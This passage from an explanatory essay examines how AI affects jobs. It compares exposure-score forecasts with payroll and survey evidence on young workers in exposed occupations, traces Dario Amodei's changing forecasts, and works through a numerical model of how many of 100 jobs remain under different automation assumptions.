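Gans also warns that two occupations with the same average exposure score can be quite different. Suppose AI could do half the work in every step of one job, and all the work in half the steps of another. Both jobs have 50% exposure, but the first worker still has to attend to every step, while the second can stop doing half of them and concentrate on the rest.

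These questions improve on simple subtraction, but they don't produce a number. Two forecasters could give sensible answers to all six and still disagree tenfold about how many lawyers will remain. Some answers also suggest larger job losses, such as when clients don't want more legal advice at the lower price.

### Why it can also understate them

A forecast can also be too low because dependence between steps can lead firms to automate several at once. When AI takes over the last step that needs a person, exposure may rise only from 95% to 100%, but the firm no longer needs anyone in that workflow.

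Eloundou and colleagues scored each step separately, based on what language models could do in early 2023, but an AI agent can now attempt a bundle of steps. Agents still failed most of the freelance projects described earlier, but they were improving quickly. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* suggests that the greatest risk to jobs may come from firms that redesign entire workflows. About half of the use of Claude's chatbot was augmentation, but when businesses built Claude into their own software, 77% of the uses were automation.

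New firms may automate more of their work than old ones because they have no existing staff or procedures to work around. If a start-up never hires junior analysts and takes customers from a firm that employs them, those jobs can disappear even if the older firm never adopts AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites early evidence that start-ups built around AI have fewer and more senior staff. The paper's own payroll data include few firms with under ten employees, so they could miss much of this effect.

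Firms can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes a sequence in which employers stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and only later replace the people they have. If 10% of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, 100 workers become 73 after three years without layoffs. This mainly hurts people looking for a first job, so it is sensible to look for early effects among them.

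### What payroll and hiring data show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, which covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

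The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate work, but showed no similar pattern where they used it to assist them. Higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously have caused that difference.

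The size of the effect is much less certain. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Data | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Payroll, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| Same, adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Same, adjusted for remote work | −15 |
| Same, adjusted for the share of graduates | −9 |
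| Payroll, 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it isn't clear whether that adjustment is right. If AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college, adjusting hides part of AI's effect. If the pandemic disrupted students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, it removes a difference that AI didn't cause. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree suggests that problems specific to graduates aren't the whole explanation.

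The government survey is a more serious challenge. Its margin of error runs from −5.5 to +1.1 points, which includes no gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and comes partly from recent changes to the survey's population weights. They also acknowledge that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and they don't present the 19% as an effect of AI.

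Studies of the whole workforce have found little change. The Yale researchers found that over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and exposure among unemployed people didn't increase. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, but this began before ChatGPT. A later Yale report also found broad stability, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calculates that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

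These results don't rule out a large effect on young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the shortfall would be only about 1% of all jobs in the sample. The Yale researchers write that their method could miss a small disruption but would clearly detect a widespread one.

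Anthropic found no clear difference in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure, though its method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. Unemployment figures can also miss people who never got a first job, because the survey usually has no previous occupation to record for them, so Anthropic looked at hiring as well. It found that 22- to 25-year-olds were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation. That result was barely statistically significant, and there was no such fall for older workers.

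Evidence on pay conflicts more directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that high exposure across 321 occupations was associated with a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, but with no detectable change in employment. The study compares whole occupations, so it could miss a fall in hiring among young workers only. The largest wage effect was among service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so something other than AI may explain part of the slowdown.

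The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) suggests that people can lose income even if pay in each job stays the same. Among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

### Dario Amodei's changing forecasts

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. In a January 2026 essay, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

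Amodei sounded more optimistic on 5 May 2026, when he said at an event with the head of JPMorgan Chase that people would fill their day with the 10% of a job that AI left them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei linked this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But Amodei also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Demand may take years to grow enough for the remaining 10% to fill people's days.

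A month later, Amodei warned that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, was less worried. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports McCrory's finding that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many steps that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, though he agreed that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had weakened.

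Amodei's original forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, less than half the lower figure he gave. The Stanford shortfall for young workers grew by four percentage points in 11 months, and at that rate it would reach 50% in about 2033. The comparison is rough, because not every entry-level white-collar worker is aged 22 to 25 and AI may not have caused the whole gap. The decline in entry-level jobs would probably have to speed up considerably for the forecast to be right.

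### A forecast for 100 workers

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an exposure of 70%. If AI takes over a share *a* of their original working time, checking its work takes back a share *c*, and output grows by a factor of *g*, the number of jobs left is

$$N = 100 \times (1 - a + c) \times g$$

The table shows how much the result depends on what happens to the leftover steps.

| Assumption | Human time per unit, compared with before | Growth in output | Jobs left |
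|---|---|---|---|
| All exposed steps disappear | 30% | None | 30 |
| AI takes over half the time, and checking takes back a tenth | 60% | 25% | 75 |
| Agents do 95%, and each person handles the leftover steps of many workflows | 5% | 25% | About 6 |
| Agents do 95%, but someone must stay with each workflow for as long as before | 100% | 25% | 125 |

In the second row, AI takes over less than the exposure score suggests, because it only speeds up some steps and firms don't use it for others. In the third, it takes over more, because newer agents can do steps that were scored as safe, or because a redesigned workflow no longer needs them. In the last row, an extreme case, the leftover steps can't be pooled, so automation saves no paid time.

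The second row could be right for some firms and the third for others. If established firms follow the second row, new firms follow the third, and each group serves half the customers, about 41 jobs remain.

Higher demand could realistically save all 100 jobs only in the second row, where output would have to grow by 67%. In the third row, output would have to grow 20-fold.

Hiring freezes could also hide the second outcome better than the third. If 10% of workers leave each year and nobody replaces them, employment falls from 100 to 75 in less than three years. Reaching 6 that way would take about 26 years, so a faster drop would require layoffs. The payroll data show less hiring and no rise in departures, which fits the second outcome, but they would look the same in the early years of the third.

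To tell which of the two outcomes is occurring, researchers would need to count the paid human hours per accepted result across the whole workflow, before and after a firm adopts AI. If output grows by a quarter, a 40% fall in those hours would turn 100 jobs into 75, while a 95% fall would leave about 6. None of the payroll or survey studies measures this. Gans asks researchers to collect similar data on the time people spend on each step before and after adoption, along with the quality of the remaining work.

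Estimates of the time AI saves depend on which output researchers count. If the developers in the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang worked the same hours as before, AI tools cut human time by 64% per commit but only 23% per release. Researchers should also include the hours staff spend correcting AI's mistakes and waiting in case an agent needs help, because the firm pays for both.
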